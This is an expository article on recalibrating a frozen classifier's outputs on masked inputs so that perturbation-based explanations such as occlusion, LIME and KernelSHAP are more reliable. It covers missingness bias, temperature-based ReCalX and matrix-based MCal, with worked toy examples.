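# Correcting a classifier's outputs before explaining it: recalibration under feature masking

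## Explaining a classifier by masking its inputs

Recalibration under feature masking is a technique for making explanations of machine-learning classifiers more reliable. A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a patient's record, to one of a fixed list of classes. To find out which parts of an input a prediction depended on, many explanation tools hide some of the parts, run the classifier again and measure how much the output changes. They usually replace the hidden parts with black pixels or an average value, and this replacement can itself change the output. Recalibration passes the classifier's outputs through a small learned function before the explanation tool uses them, without changing the classifier.

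Hiding input features in this way is called masking, or ablation. It produces an attribution, which is a score for how much each input feature contributed to the output. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 published explanation methods that work by removing features, including several of the most widely used. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP illustrate how these methods convert the classifier's outputs on masked inputs into scores.

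### Logits, probabilities and two measures of error

A neural classifier first computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. Suppose a classifier tells dogs from cats, and for some photograph its logits are 2.2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". The softmax function turns logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $e^{2.2}$ is about 9 and $e^0$ is 1, so "dog" gets 9/10 = 0.90 and "cat" gets 0.10. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 5.2 and 3 would give the same probabilities.

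Cross-entropy is a loss that measures how wrong a prediction is. For a single example it is $-\log p_y$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm and $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gave to the true class. If the photograph shows a dog, the loss is $-\log 0.90 \approx 0.11$. If it shows a cat, the loss is $-\log 0.10 \approx 2.30$. Training a classifier usually means adjusting its weights until the average loss is low.

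The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole probability distributions:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and positive otherwise. With $P = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $Q = (0.9, 0.1)$, it is about 0.51. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.37, so the order matters. When $P$ puts all its weight on the true class, the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy.

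### The masked output

Let an input $x$ have $d$ features. In a table a feature is a column, and in a sentence it is a word. In an image it could be a pixel, but tools usually work with square patches or with superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels. Pick a set $S$ of features to keep, and replace all the others with a stand-in value. If $\pi(x,S)$ denotes the resulting input and $f$ the classifier, the masked output is

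$$f_S(x) = f(\pi(x,S))$$

From this output, a tool normally tracks only the probability of the clean prediction, the class that the model predicts for the unmasked input. The mask level is the fraction of features replaced, $(d-|S|)/d$.

We can divide the same dog photograph into three patches: the head, the body and the grass. Each patch is either kept or replaced with black, which gives eight versions of the photograph. The probabilities below are invented, but readers can check everything that follows against them by hand.

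| Patches kept | Mask level | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| head, body, grass | 0 | 0.90 |
| head, body | 1/3 | 0.90 |
| head, grass | 1/3 | 0.80 |
| body, grass | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| head | 2/3 | 0.70 |
| body | 2/3 | 0.40 |
| grass | 2/3 | 0.10 |
| none | 1 | 0.10 |

### Occlusion

The simplest tool masks one feature at a time and takes the difference. Writing $D$ for the full set of features,

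$$a_i = f_D(x) - f_{D\setminus\{i\}}(x)$$

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top class became "tennis ball" when the ball was still in view.

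For the toy photograph, occlusion gives the head a score of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, the body 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and the grass 0. The method needs only one query per feature plus one for the clean input, but it can understate features whose evidence overlaps. The body alone raises the classifier's output for "dog" from 0.10 to 0.40, yet it scores only 0.10 because the head compensates for most of the loss when the body is masked. Covert and colleagues note that correlated features can all score near zero this way, even when they matter a great deal as a group.

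### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) masks many features at once, in many random combinations, and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random set of features to keep, with the size of the set random too.
2. Run the classifier on the masked input and record the probability of the class under study.
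3. Give the sample a weight $\pi(S)$ that shrinks with its distance from the original input. Their choice was $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. After a few thousand samples, fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which features were present.

The fit minimises a weighted squared error:

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(f_S(x) - b_0 - \sum_{i\in S} b_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(b)$$

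The coefficients $b_i$ are the attributions. The term $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short. In the original version, it allows at most $K$ features to have a non-zero coefficient. Most of the computing time is spent running the classifier. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds for a random forest on a laptop and about ten minutes for a large image network.

For the toy photograph all eight masks fit in the sum, so there is no need to sample. Let the weight halve with each further patch masked (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8) and drop $\Omega$. With these particular weights each coefficient turns out to be an average of the patch's effect over the four states of the other two patches, in the proportions 4:2:2:1. The head's effect is 0.40 with both others present, 0.50 with only the body, 0.70 with only the grass and 0.60 with neither, so

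$$b_{\text{head}} = \frac{4(0.40)+2(0.50)+2(0.70)+0.60}{9} \approx 0.51$$

The body gets a weight of 0.21 and the grass 0.04, with an intercept $b_0$ of 0.17. The body scores much higher than under occlusion because some of the samples show it without the head. The fitted model gives the whole photograph a score of 0.94, while the classifier gives it 0.90, since LIME does not require the two to agree.

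### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's joint earnings among its members. Applied to a classifier, the features are the members and the masked output is what they earn. Start with everything masked and uncover the features one by one in some order, crediting each with the change at the moment it appears. Then average over all possible orders, a form that *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) uses to connect the Shapley value with linear fits of the LIME kind:

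$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{r}\Big[f_{B_i^r\cup\{i\}}(x) - f_{B_i^r}(x)\Big]$$

where $B_i^r$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $r$. Three patches have six orders. The head earns 0.60 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.50 straight after the body, 0.70 straight after the grass, and 0.40 in the two orders where it comes last. That averages to 0.53. The same sum gives the body 0.23 and the grass 0.03.

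Before rounding, the three values add up to exactly 0.80, the gap between the clean output (0.90) and the fully masked one (0.10). Game theorists call this property efficiency. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only the Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the scores sum to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature whose contribution grows never gets a lower score. LIME's usual settings violate at least one of these conditions, which led to the 0.94.

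The trouble is cost. An exact calculation needs all $2^d$ masks, and for an image cut into 14 by 14 patches that is about $10^{59}$. Lundberg and Lee found a way round through LIME's own regression. Drop $\Omega$, use the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

and the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. The resulting method is KernelSHAP. In practice it fits the regression to a sample of masks, which makes its answers estimates.

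The weight is infinite for the full and empty sets, so the fit must match those two outputs exactly. In the toy case, this fixes the intercept at 0.10 and the sum of the scores at 0.80. The six remaining masks all have weight 1/3, and the fit can be solved by hand. The average of each patch's effect when it is uncovered first and its effect when it is uncovered last is 0.50 for the head, 0.20 for the body and 0 for the grass. These averages sum to 0.70, which is 0.10 short of the required 0.80. Sharing that 0.10 equally gives scores of 0.53, 0.23 and 0.03, as before.

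| | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Shapley values (KernelSHAP) | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

All three methods give the same ranking here, but they use very different masked inputs. Occlusion masks at most one feature at a time. LIME includes heavily masked inputs but gives them less weight. KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric, so with ten features, a mask that keeps one feature gets the same weight as a mask that keeps nine, and about seventy times the weight of any single mask that keeps five. A good part of a KernelSHAP explanation therefore depends on inputs that are almost entirely the stand-in.

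### Why there has to be a stand-in

A convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers through the 2010s, slides small filters over a full grid of pixels. As Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, put it, nobody can leave a "hole" in the image for such a network to ignore. Every position needs some number, and black is a number like any other. (Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, can skip patches altogether.)

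The same problem is easier to see in tabular data. A model trained on twenty columns takes twenty numbers as input, and most models cannot run with only nineteen. An early Shapley-based method trained a separate model for every subset of columns, but twenty columns would require more than a million models, and the explanation would no longer describe the model in use.

A sentence with half its words deleted rarely appears in a classifier's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) lists deletion as one of five ways to remove a word, all of which can produce inputs unlike the training data. Jain and colleagues therefore seem too generous in treating text as the unproblematic case on the grounds that words can simply be deleted.

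| Input | Common stand-ins |
|---|---|
| Image | black (zero) pixels; grey or the mean colour; a blurred copy of the region; random noise; content painted in by a generative model |
| Text | a special mask token or placeholder word; a vector of zeros in place of the word's numerical code; blocking the model's attention to the word; deleting the word; averaging the output over plausible substitutes |
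| Table | the column's mean; zero; values drawn from other rows, with the outputs averaged |

None of these replacements is neutral. A zero can carry meaning. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model in which a blood sugar of 0 stands for "missing", although a real reading of 0 would be fatal. Blurring removes fine detail, but a blurred mountain can still be recognised as a mountain. The mean is better founded than it looks, but only under certain assumptions. Lundberg and Lee want to compute the model's average output given the remaining features. Plugging in the mean gives that average if the features are independent of one another and the model is linear, but a neural network is not linear. For images, *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested single values, noise, local averages and shuffles, and frequency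 filters. It found no existing replacement that both removed the information and kept the image similar to the model's training data.

### Correcting the outputs

In the last row of the toy table, the classifier's output for an entirely black picture is 0.10 for "dog", which means 0.90 for "cat". A black picture holds no evidence about dogs or cats, so if the two are equally common, a sensible output would be 0.50. This oddity affects the explanation because, by efficiency, the Shapley values sum to 0.80. They would sum to only 0.40 if the output for the black picture were 0.50. None of the three tools can detect the problem, because they receive only the numbers $f_S(x)$ from the classifier.

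That is also what makes a repair from outside possible. An output correction is a function $R$, fitted in advance on masked examples, that takes the logits of the frozen classifier and returns adjusted ones. If $z$ denotes the classifier's logits, the explanation tool reads

$$\tilde f_S(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(R(z(\pi(x,S)))\big)$$

in place of $f_S(x)$. The tool queries this wrapped model exactly as it would have queried the original, with the same masks, the same stand-in and the same formulas for the scores. The trained weights stay as they are. $R$ may also depend on the mask level, which is easy to supply, since whoever applies the mask can count the features it covers.

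There are two main ways to recalibrate a classifier's outputs for masked inputs. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) introduces ReCalX, which divides the logits by a positive number fitted separately for each range of mask levels. This changes the confidence of a prediction without changing the predicted class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) introduces MCal, which multiplies the logits by a learned matrix and adds a learned offset, so it can also change the predicted class. The matrix and offset are fitted so that masked inputs reproduce the clean prediction.

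## How masking distorts a classifier's outputs

Masking removes information, so any classifier should do worse on masked inputs than on clean ones. Output corrections target two kinds of error beyond those due to this lost information. MCal targets class skew, where masking shifts predictions towards particular classes, and ReCalX targets miscalibration, where the classifier's confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

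A classifier can have either problem without the other. Take 100 photographs, 50 of dogs and 50 of cats, with half of each one masked. Two invented classifiers, both perfect on the clean versions, give these results:

| | Predicts "dog" | Predicts "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 50 photographs at 95% confidence, 35 right | 50 photographs at 95% confidence, 35 right |
| Classifier B | 20 photographs at 90% confidence, 18 right | 80 photographs at 60% confidence, 48 right |

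Classifier A has no skew, since it still splits the photographs evenly, but it is overconfident: its confidence is 95%, and it is right 70% of the time. Classifier B's confidence exactly matches its accuracy in both columns, yet it predicts "cat" 80 times when there are only 50 cats. This skew isn't necessarily a fault, because if the visible halves of 32 dog photographs look just like those of 48 cat photographs, the best available answer for all 80 is "cat" at 60% confidence.

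### Missingness bias in image classifiers

Jain and colleagues used the term missingness bias for the part of the shift caused by the masking itself rather than by the lost information. They compared two networks of similar size: ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, and ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. Both classified photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels step by step from 10,000 test photographs, blacking out the patches for the ResNet and leaving them out of the computation for the transformer.

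They tracked three quantities as the mask level rose:

- **Class entropy.** If $q_k$ is the share of images that the model assigns to class $k$, the entropy is $-\sum_k q_k \log q_k$. It is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ when the model uses all 1,000 classes equally often and 0 when it gives every image the same class.
- **Unchanged predictions.** This is the share of images that keep their clean prediction.
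- **Similarity of the new class to the old one.** When a prediction changed, they measured how closely the two classes are related in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

The ResNet did badly on all three. With a quarter of the image masked, its predictions were largely unrelated to the image. With half masked, they were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least salient patches first. The ResNet classified one partly masked image of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. The transformer's predictions for the same image were "flatworm" or, at worst, "sea slug". Overall, its predictions remained spread about evenly across the classes.

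In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) ran a test similar to Jain and colleagues' on ResNet-50 and averaged the results over all mask levels. When they blacked out patches in random order, accuracy averaged 18% and class entropy 2.6. When they masked the most salient patches first, the averages were 34% and 4.6. Loss of information would produce the opposite order, because the salient patches hold more of the evidence. They attribute the result to the pattern of the masks, since scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the salient patches tend to form one connected blob. With one common type of superpixel, whose irregular shapes don't form a grid, accuracy followed the expected order, averaging 40% for random masking and 12% for most salient first.

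The colour and outline of a mask can also affect which class the network predicts. In the same experiments, the network often misclassified a prairie grouse as a black grouse when black pixels covered the bird. But a black mask in the shape of the sunglasses it covered helped the network correctly predict "sunglasses".

The ResNet and the transformer differed in both architecture and the way patches were removed, so Jain and colleagues also ran the transformer with blacked-out patches. It showed more bias than with dropped patches but still far less than the ResNet. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) had already tested both kinds of network with blacked-out patches. With half of each image gone, a ResNet50 scored 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, while a transformer of about the same size scored 70%. The visible half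 therefore still contained enough information to recognise most of the images, but the ResNet failed to use it.

Later results don't support the conclusion that convolution is to blame. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) included ConvNeXt, a newer family of convolutional networks, in a test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen patches blacked out. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

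| Mask level | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | ConvNeXt, smallest | ConvNeXt, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| 0.1 | 75.3 | 95.4 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| 0.3 | 17.9 | 92.4 | 90.0 | 95.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 85.1 | 70.1 | 88.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 62.6 | 44.7 | 71.3 |

How much masking distorts a classifier's outputs seems to depend a good deal on its training. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 was far more robust to masking if its training had included images with parts greyed out. Jain and colleagues trained both of their networks the same basic way, without such images, so training data can't explain the gap they found between the two. But their ResNet was an older design with a plain training recipe, so their result for it probably overstates the problem for a typical image classifier today.

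### LIME explanations of a biased classifier

Jain and colleagues then tested how the bias affects LIME. They computed LIME explanations using eight different solid colours to fill the masked patches, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, explanations made with two different colours agreed on the important patches hardly more often than two random rankings would.

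In a second experiment, they masked the patches that an explanation ranked highest and counted how many predictions changed. If the explanation is good, masking only a few patches should change many predictions. They tried four rankings on each network: its own LIME explanation, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random ranking. On the transformer, its own explanation worked best. On the ResNet, all four did about equally well, so its LIME explanations were indistinguishable from random rankings in this test.

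This second result is weaker than it sounds, because the test itself masks patches. A ResNet changes its prediction when almost any patches turn black, so even a perfect ranking of the patches could score no better than a random one. Jain and colleagues attribute the tie to bias during the evaluation.

The colour experiment doesn't have this weakness, and neither does a check by Balasubramanian and Feizi. On 512 images, they compared LIME scores for a ResNet-50 with the outline of the object, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Masking with black patches gave a similarity of 0.02, and grey patches gave 0.08. A masking method that keeps the stand-in from spreading through the network's layers gave 0.25. An object's outline is only a rough guide to what a network relies on, but the network was the same in all three cases, so the differences come from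 the masking.

### A brain scan

Sridhar and colleagues found class skew in a vision transformer they had fine-tuned on brain scans with four classes: three kinds of tumour, and no tumour. For one scan, the model correctly predicted "tumor" both from the clean image and from a version that kept only some of the relevant patches. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour in view, the prediction changed to "healthy".

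Blacking out the irrelevant patches lowers the probability of "tumor", so an explanation tool like occlusion or LIME would wrongly score those patches as evidence for a tumour.

The same drift towards "healthy" appeared across the dataset. Some of it would be reasonable under random masking, since a mask that covers the tumour leaves a scan with no visible sign of disease. To test whether this explained the drift, Sridhar and colleagues left the central patches unmasked, where a tumour is most likely to be, and the skew persisted. The control isn't perfect because not every tumour is in the centre, but lost information is unlikely to explain the whole drift. The example also shows that a transformer can have missingness bias when the tool blacks patches out.

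### A formula for missingness bias

To put a number on the skew, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs. Let $q^{\text{clean}}_k$ be the share of clean inputs for which class $k$ comes out on top, and $q^{\text{masked}}_k$ the same share for masked inputs. Then

$$\text{MissingnessBias}(f) = D_{KL}\big(q^{\text{masked}}\,\|\,q^{\text{clean}}\big) = \sum_k q^{\text{masked}}_k \log\frac{q^{\text{masked}}_k}{q^{\text{clean}}_k}$$

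In the masked inputs, each feature is masked independently with a fixed probability. Classifier B from the start of this section goes from an even split to 80% "cat" and 20% "dog", so its score is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$, while Classifier A's score is 0.

Sridhar and colleagues credit the measure to Jain and colleagues, who reported entropy rather than a KL divergence. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over $K$ classes, the KL divergence equals $\ln K$ minus the entropy of the masked predictions. ResNet-50 with random black patches has an average entropy of 2.6 on ImageNet, which corresponds to a missingness bias of about 4.3, out of a possible 6.9.

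The formula uses only the totals for each class, and two simple cases show what that costs.

Suppose dogs and cats are equally common, and masking makes the classifier call every dog a cat and every cat a dog. The totals are 50/50 before and after, so the score is 0, although every masked prediction is wrong. Real classifiers won't swap every label, but the score still misses errors whenever those in one direction balance those in the other. The share of unchanged predictions, which Jain and colleagues also tracked, would reveal the swap.

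**An ideal predictor that receives no information.** Suppose 60% of the inputs belong to one class and 40% to the other, and an ideal predictor gets every clean input right. Now mask everything. The best it can do is to give the larger class a probability of 0.6 every time. Its confidence is exactly right, and no other rule has a higher accuracy. But the larger class now comes out on top for every input, so the masked frequencies are 1 and 0, and the score is

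$$1\cdot\ln\frac{1}{0.6} + 0 \approx 0.51$$

To score 0, the predictor would have to name the smaller class 40% of the time without any evidence. Its accuracy would then fall from 60% to $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. (With the two distributions in the opposite order, the ideal predictor's score would be infinite, because the smaller class never comes out on top.)

The penalty arises because the formula keeps only the top class. A version that averaged the probabilities instead would give the ideal predictor a score of 0 at every mask level, since the predictor's probabilities always average 60/40, but it would still not detect the swap.

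A high score is therefore good evidence of a fault only when there is reason to think a better predictor would not have drifted. There is such a reason on ImageNet, because the classes are balanced and a transformer that sees the same half of the image recognises most of the objects. The evidence is weaker for a dataset with unequal classes at high mask levels. Sridhar and colleagues mask up to 15/16 of an image, and some of the bias they measure in such cases may be the correct response to having almost no information.

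### Confidence at different mask levels

Miscalibration must be measured separately because the formula for missingness bias does not include confidence. Decker and colleagues estimated the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies at each mask level. They tested two kinds of neural network on ten tabular datasets, replacing masked values with column means, and four image classifiers on ImageNet, replacing masked pixels with black.

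On the tabular data, the error tended to rise steadily with the mask level for both kinds of network, and it also grew with masking for most of the image classifiers. Full masking shows why high levels are difficult. Fully masked photographs are all the same black picture, so the classifier gives the same output for all of them. That output is calibrated only if it equals the overall class frequencies, and ordinary training does not reward a classifier for learning this. If half of the photographs show cats, the toy classifier from the previous section is wrong about black pictures half the time at 90% confidence, and its class skew is the largest possible.

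The exception was a ResNet50, whose calibration was worst at low mask levels, even though this design loses accuracy quickly under masking. Calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy, so a classifier that is right only 2% of the time is still perfectly calibrated if its confidence is 2%.

Decker and colleagues don't explain the exception, but two of their other results suggest that the ResNet50's probabilities were miscalibrated before any masking. Dividing its logits by a single number fitted on clean images removed almost three quarters of its average error. Blurring the hidden regions instead of blacking them out cut the largest error by more than two thirds for the other three image classifiers but barely changed it for the ResNet50. If the ResNet50 was already miscalibrated, its peak at low masking levels is mostly an ordinary calibration problem that the explanation tool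 inherits, while masking causes the rise in the other models.

How much masking harms an explanation depends on the explanation tool as well as the classifier. Occlusion uses low mask levels, where the ResNet50 is least reliable, while KernelSHAP relies heavily on high levels, where most of the other models have their largest errors.

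## Correcting confidence according to how much is masked

ReCalX builds on temperature scaling, an established way of calibrating neural networks, and makes the size of the correction depend on the mask level.

### Measuring calibration

If a classifier is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at 80% confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks tend to be overconfident. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network was close to its accuracy, while that of a 110-layer ResNet was well above it. Training may be part of the reason, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its cross-entropy by becoming more confident. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while cross-entropy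 on the same test images got worse, which means the network was getting better at picking the class but worse at estimating probabilities.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

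where $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall into group $m$. For the invented Classifier A, which is right 70% of the time at 95% confidence, this comes to 0.25.

Decker and colleagues use a different measure, based on the KL divergence:

$$CE_{KL}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P_{Y|f(X)}\,\|\,f(X)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(X)$ is the full list of probabilities that the classifier outputs, and $P_{Y|f(X)}$ gives the true class frequencies among all inputs with that output. Classifier A scores $0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.95}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.05}\approx 0.32$. The KL version penalizes misplaced near-certainty much more heavily. A classifier that is right 80% of the time at 99% confidence and one that is right 60% of the time at 79% confidence both have a gap of 19 points, but with two classes their KL errors are 0.43 and 0.09. The main reason for choosing the KL version, though, is its exact relationship to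 cross-entropy, which the theory behind ReCalX depends on.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$f(x;T)_k = \frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

With logits of 2.2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is 0.90 at $T=1$. It drops to 0.75 at $T=2$ and rises to 0.99 at $T=0.5$. As $T$ grows without limit, all classes approach the same probability. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

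One chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on labelled examples the classifier did not train on. Guo and colleagues derived temperature scaling from Platt scaling, an older technique for two classes that multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another. Temperature scaling keeps only the multiplication, yet they found it surprisingly effective on most of their image and text datasets.

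Their method assumes that the fitting examples come from the same distribution as the classifier's later inputs. Masked inputs violate that assumption. In *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022), Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy proposed calibrating a classifier before explaining it, but only on clean inputs. Decker and colleagues consider this insufficient because an explanation tool gets most of its numbers from masked inputs, where a temperature fitted on clean ones may correct confidence by the wrong amount or even in the wrong direction.

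A case of the second kind is easy to construct. Suppose a two-class classifier is slightly underconfident on clean inputs, right 99% of the time at 95% confidence. The fitted temperature is $\ln 19/\ln 99\approx 0.64$, which raises confidence on all inputs. If the classifier had 90% confidence and 80% accuracy on masked inputs, this temperature raises its confidence on them to 97% and its calibration error from 0.04 to 0.22.

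### The predictive power of a set of features

Decker and colleagues' main theoretical result concerns global explanations, which rank features by how much they help the classifier across a whole dataset. Following earlier work by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, they define the predictive power of a feature set $S$ as the reduction in average loss when the classifier receives the features in $S$ instead of a fully masked input:

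$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\emptyset(X),Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_S(X),Y)\big]$$

With cross-entropy as the loss $L$, this splits into three parts. Take all the inputs for which the masked classifier outputs the same probabilities $q$, and let $P$ be the true class frequencies among them. Their average loss is

$$-\sum_k P_k\log q_k \;=\; -\sum_k P_k\log P_k \;+\; D_{KL}(P\,\|\,q)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even if the output matched the true frequencies. Averaged over all outputs, it equals $H(Y)-I(f_S(X),Y)$, where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before anyone sees the output, and the mutual information $I$ is how much the output reduces it. The second term averages to the calibration error.

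For a fully masked input, the calculation is simpler. If the stand-in is black or a column mean, the output $f_\emptyset$ is the same for every input and so carries no information about the class. Its average loss is $H(Y)+D_{KL}(P_Y\|f_\emptyset)$, where $P_Y$ holds the overall class frequencies. Subtracting one loss from the other gives the theorem:

$$v(S)=\underbrace{D_{KL}(P_Y\,\|\,f_\emptyset)}_{\text{baseline bias}}+\underbrace{I(f_S(X),Y)}_{\text{mutual information}}-\underbrace{CE_{KL}(f_S)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

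If the classifier is perfectly calibrated under every mask, the outer terms are zero and the predictive power of a feature set equals the information the masked output contains about the class.

The formula must also subtract $I(f_\emptyset(X),Y)$ when the replacement for masked features varies with the input. With blurring, for example, the fully masked output still carries some information about the class. Decker and colleagues use blurring in some experiments, but their theorem as written applies only to a constant baseline.

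#### A worked example

Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the classifier outputs 50/50 for a fully masked input, as it should. Some set of features allows it to be right 80% of the time, for both classes alike, but it makes these predictions at 99% confidence. The baseline bias is 0, and the other two terms are

$$I=\ln 2-\big(-0.8\ln 0.8-0.2\ln 0.2\big)\approx 0.693-0.500=0.193$$

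$$CE_{KL}=0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.99}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.01}\approx 0.429$$

The predictive power is therefore $0.193-0.429=-0.236$. A set of features that raises accuracy from 50% to 80% is rated worse than no features, because each wrong prediction at 99% confidence has a cross-entropy of 4.6.

A temperature can correct this completely. A confidence of 99% corresponds to a difference of $\ln 99\approx 4.60$ between the two logits, and 80% corresponds to $\ln 4\approx 1.39$. Dividing the logits by $T=4.60/1.39\approx 3.3$ turns every 99% into 80%, which removes the calibration error. The mutual information stays at 0.193 because dividing by a known number is reversible, so the predictive power becomes +0.193.

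A badly calibrated baseline distorts the result in the other direction. In the toy dog photograph example, the classifier assigned an entirely black picture 0.10 for "dog" and 0.90 for "cat". With balanced classes, that gives a baseline bias of 0.511, which the formula adds to the predictive power of every non-empty set of features.

| Fully masked output | Confidence with the features in $S$ | Baseline bias | Mutual information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
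|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 99% | 0 | 0.193 | 0.429 | −0.236 |
| 50/50 | 80% | 0 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 10/90 | 99% | 0.511 | 0.193 | 0.429 | 0.275 |
| 10/90 | 80% | 0.511 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.704 |

The last row shows the estimate when the partly masked inputs are corrected but the fully masked one is not. The result, 0.704, is more than $\ln 2\approx 0.693$, the total information in a choice between two equally common classes, even though the classifier is still wrong one time in five with these features. Correcting only some mask levels can thus leave the estimate further from the truth than correcting none.

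### The ReCalX algorithm

*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier workshop version of the work, gives pseudocode for ReCalX. The procedure needs a trained classifier, labelled validation examples, a number of bins $B$ and a number of masks per example $M$.

1. Divide the mask levels from 0 to 1 into $B$ bins of equal width. With $B=10$, the first bin covers levels from 0 to 0.1, the second from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. Set every temperature to 1.
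2. Take one bin, and set its running total of loss to 0.
3. For each validation example, draw $M$ random sets of features to keep, such that the mask level falls inside the bin.
4. Mask the example accordingly, run the classifier, divide the logits by the bin's temperature, and add the cross-entropy to the total. The target is the example's true label.
5. Find the temperature that makes the total as small as possible, using a standard numerical optimiser called L-BFGS.
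6. Repeat for the next bin, and return the list of $B$ temperatures.

When an explanation tool submits a masked input, ReCalX computes the mask level, looks up the temperature for that level's bin, divides the logits by it and applies the softmax. Decker and colleagues say this adds only milliseconds.

Fitting the temperatures also takes little compute. The logits don't depend on the temperature, so the classifier processes each masked example only once, and the optimiser then searches for a single number per bin. The loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so any local minimum is also the global one. Decker and colleagues used 200 validation examples and 10 masked versions of each per level, or 2,000 masked inputs per bin. With ten bins, that is 20,000 runs of the classifier, about as many as four LIME explanations at 5,000 samples each. The temperatures can then be reused for every later explanation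 with the same classifier and stand-in.

The choice of target in step 4 matters a lot. ReCalX fits to the true labels, so when a mask hides the evidence, it lowers the confidence to match the classifier's remaining accuracy. For a black picture and two balanced classes, the best temperature is infinite, which gives 50/50. If the classes were split 60/40 and the black picture made the classifier favour the rarer one, temperature scaling could still do no better than 50/50, leaving a small error of 0.02.

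Binning makes the correction less precise at both ends of the scale. An unmasked input has level 0 and shares the first bin with lightly masked ones, so ReCalX also rescales the clean prediction's confidence, using a temperature fitted mainly on the masked inputs. A fully masked input shares the last bin with inputs that are at least 90% masked. For an image cut into 196 patches, that bin covers twenty levels, so its temperature may not be the best one for the fully masked input. KernelSHAP must match the fully masked output exactly, so any bias left in this baseline directly affects the scores. Fitting a separate temperature for the fully masked input would be an easy improvement.

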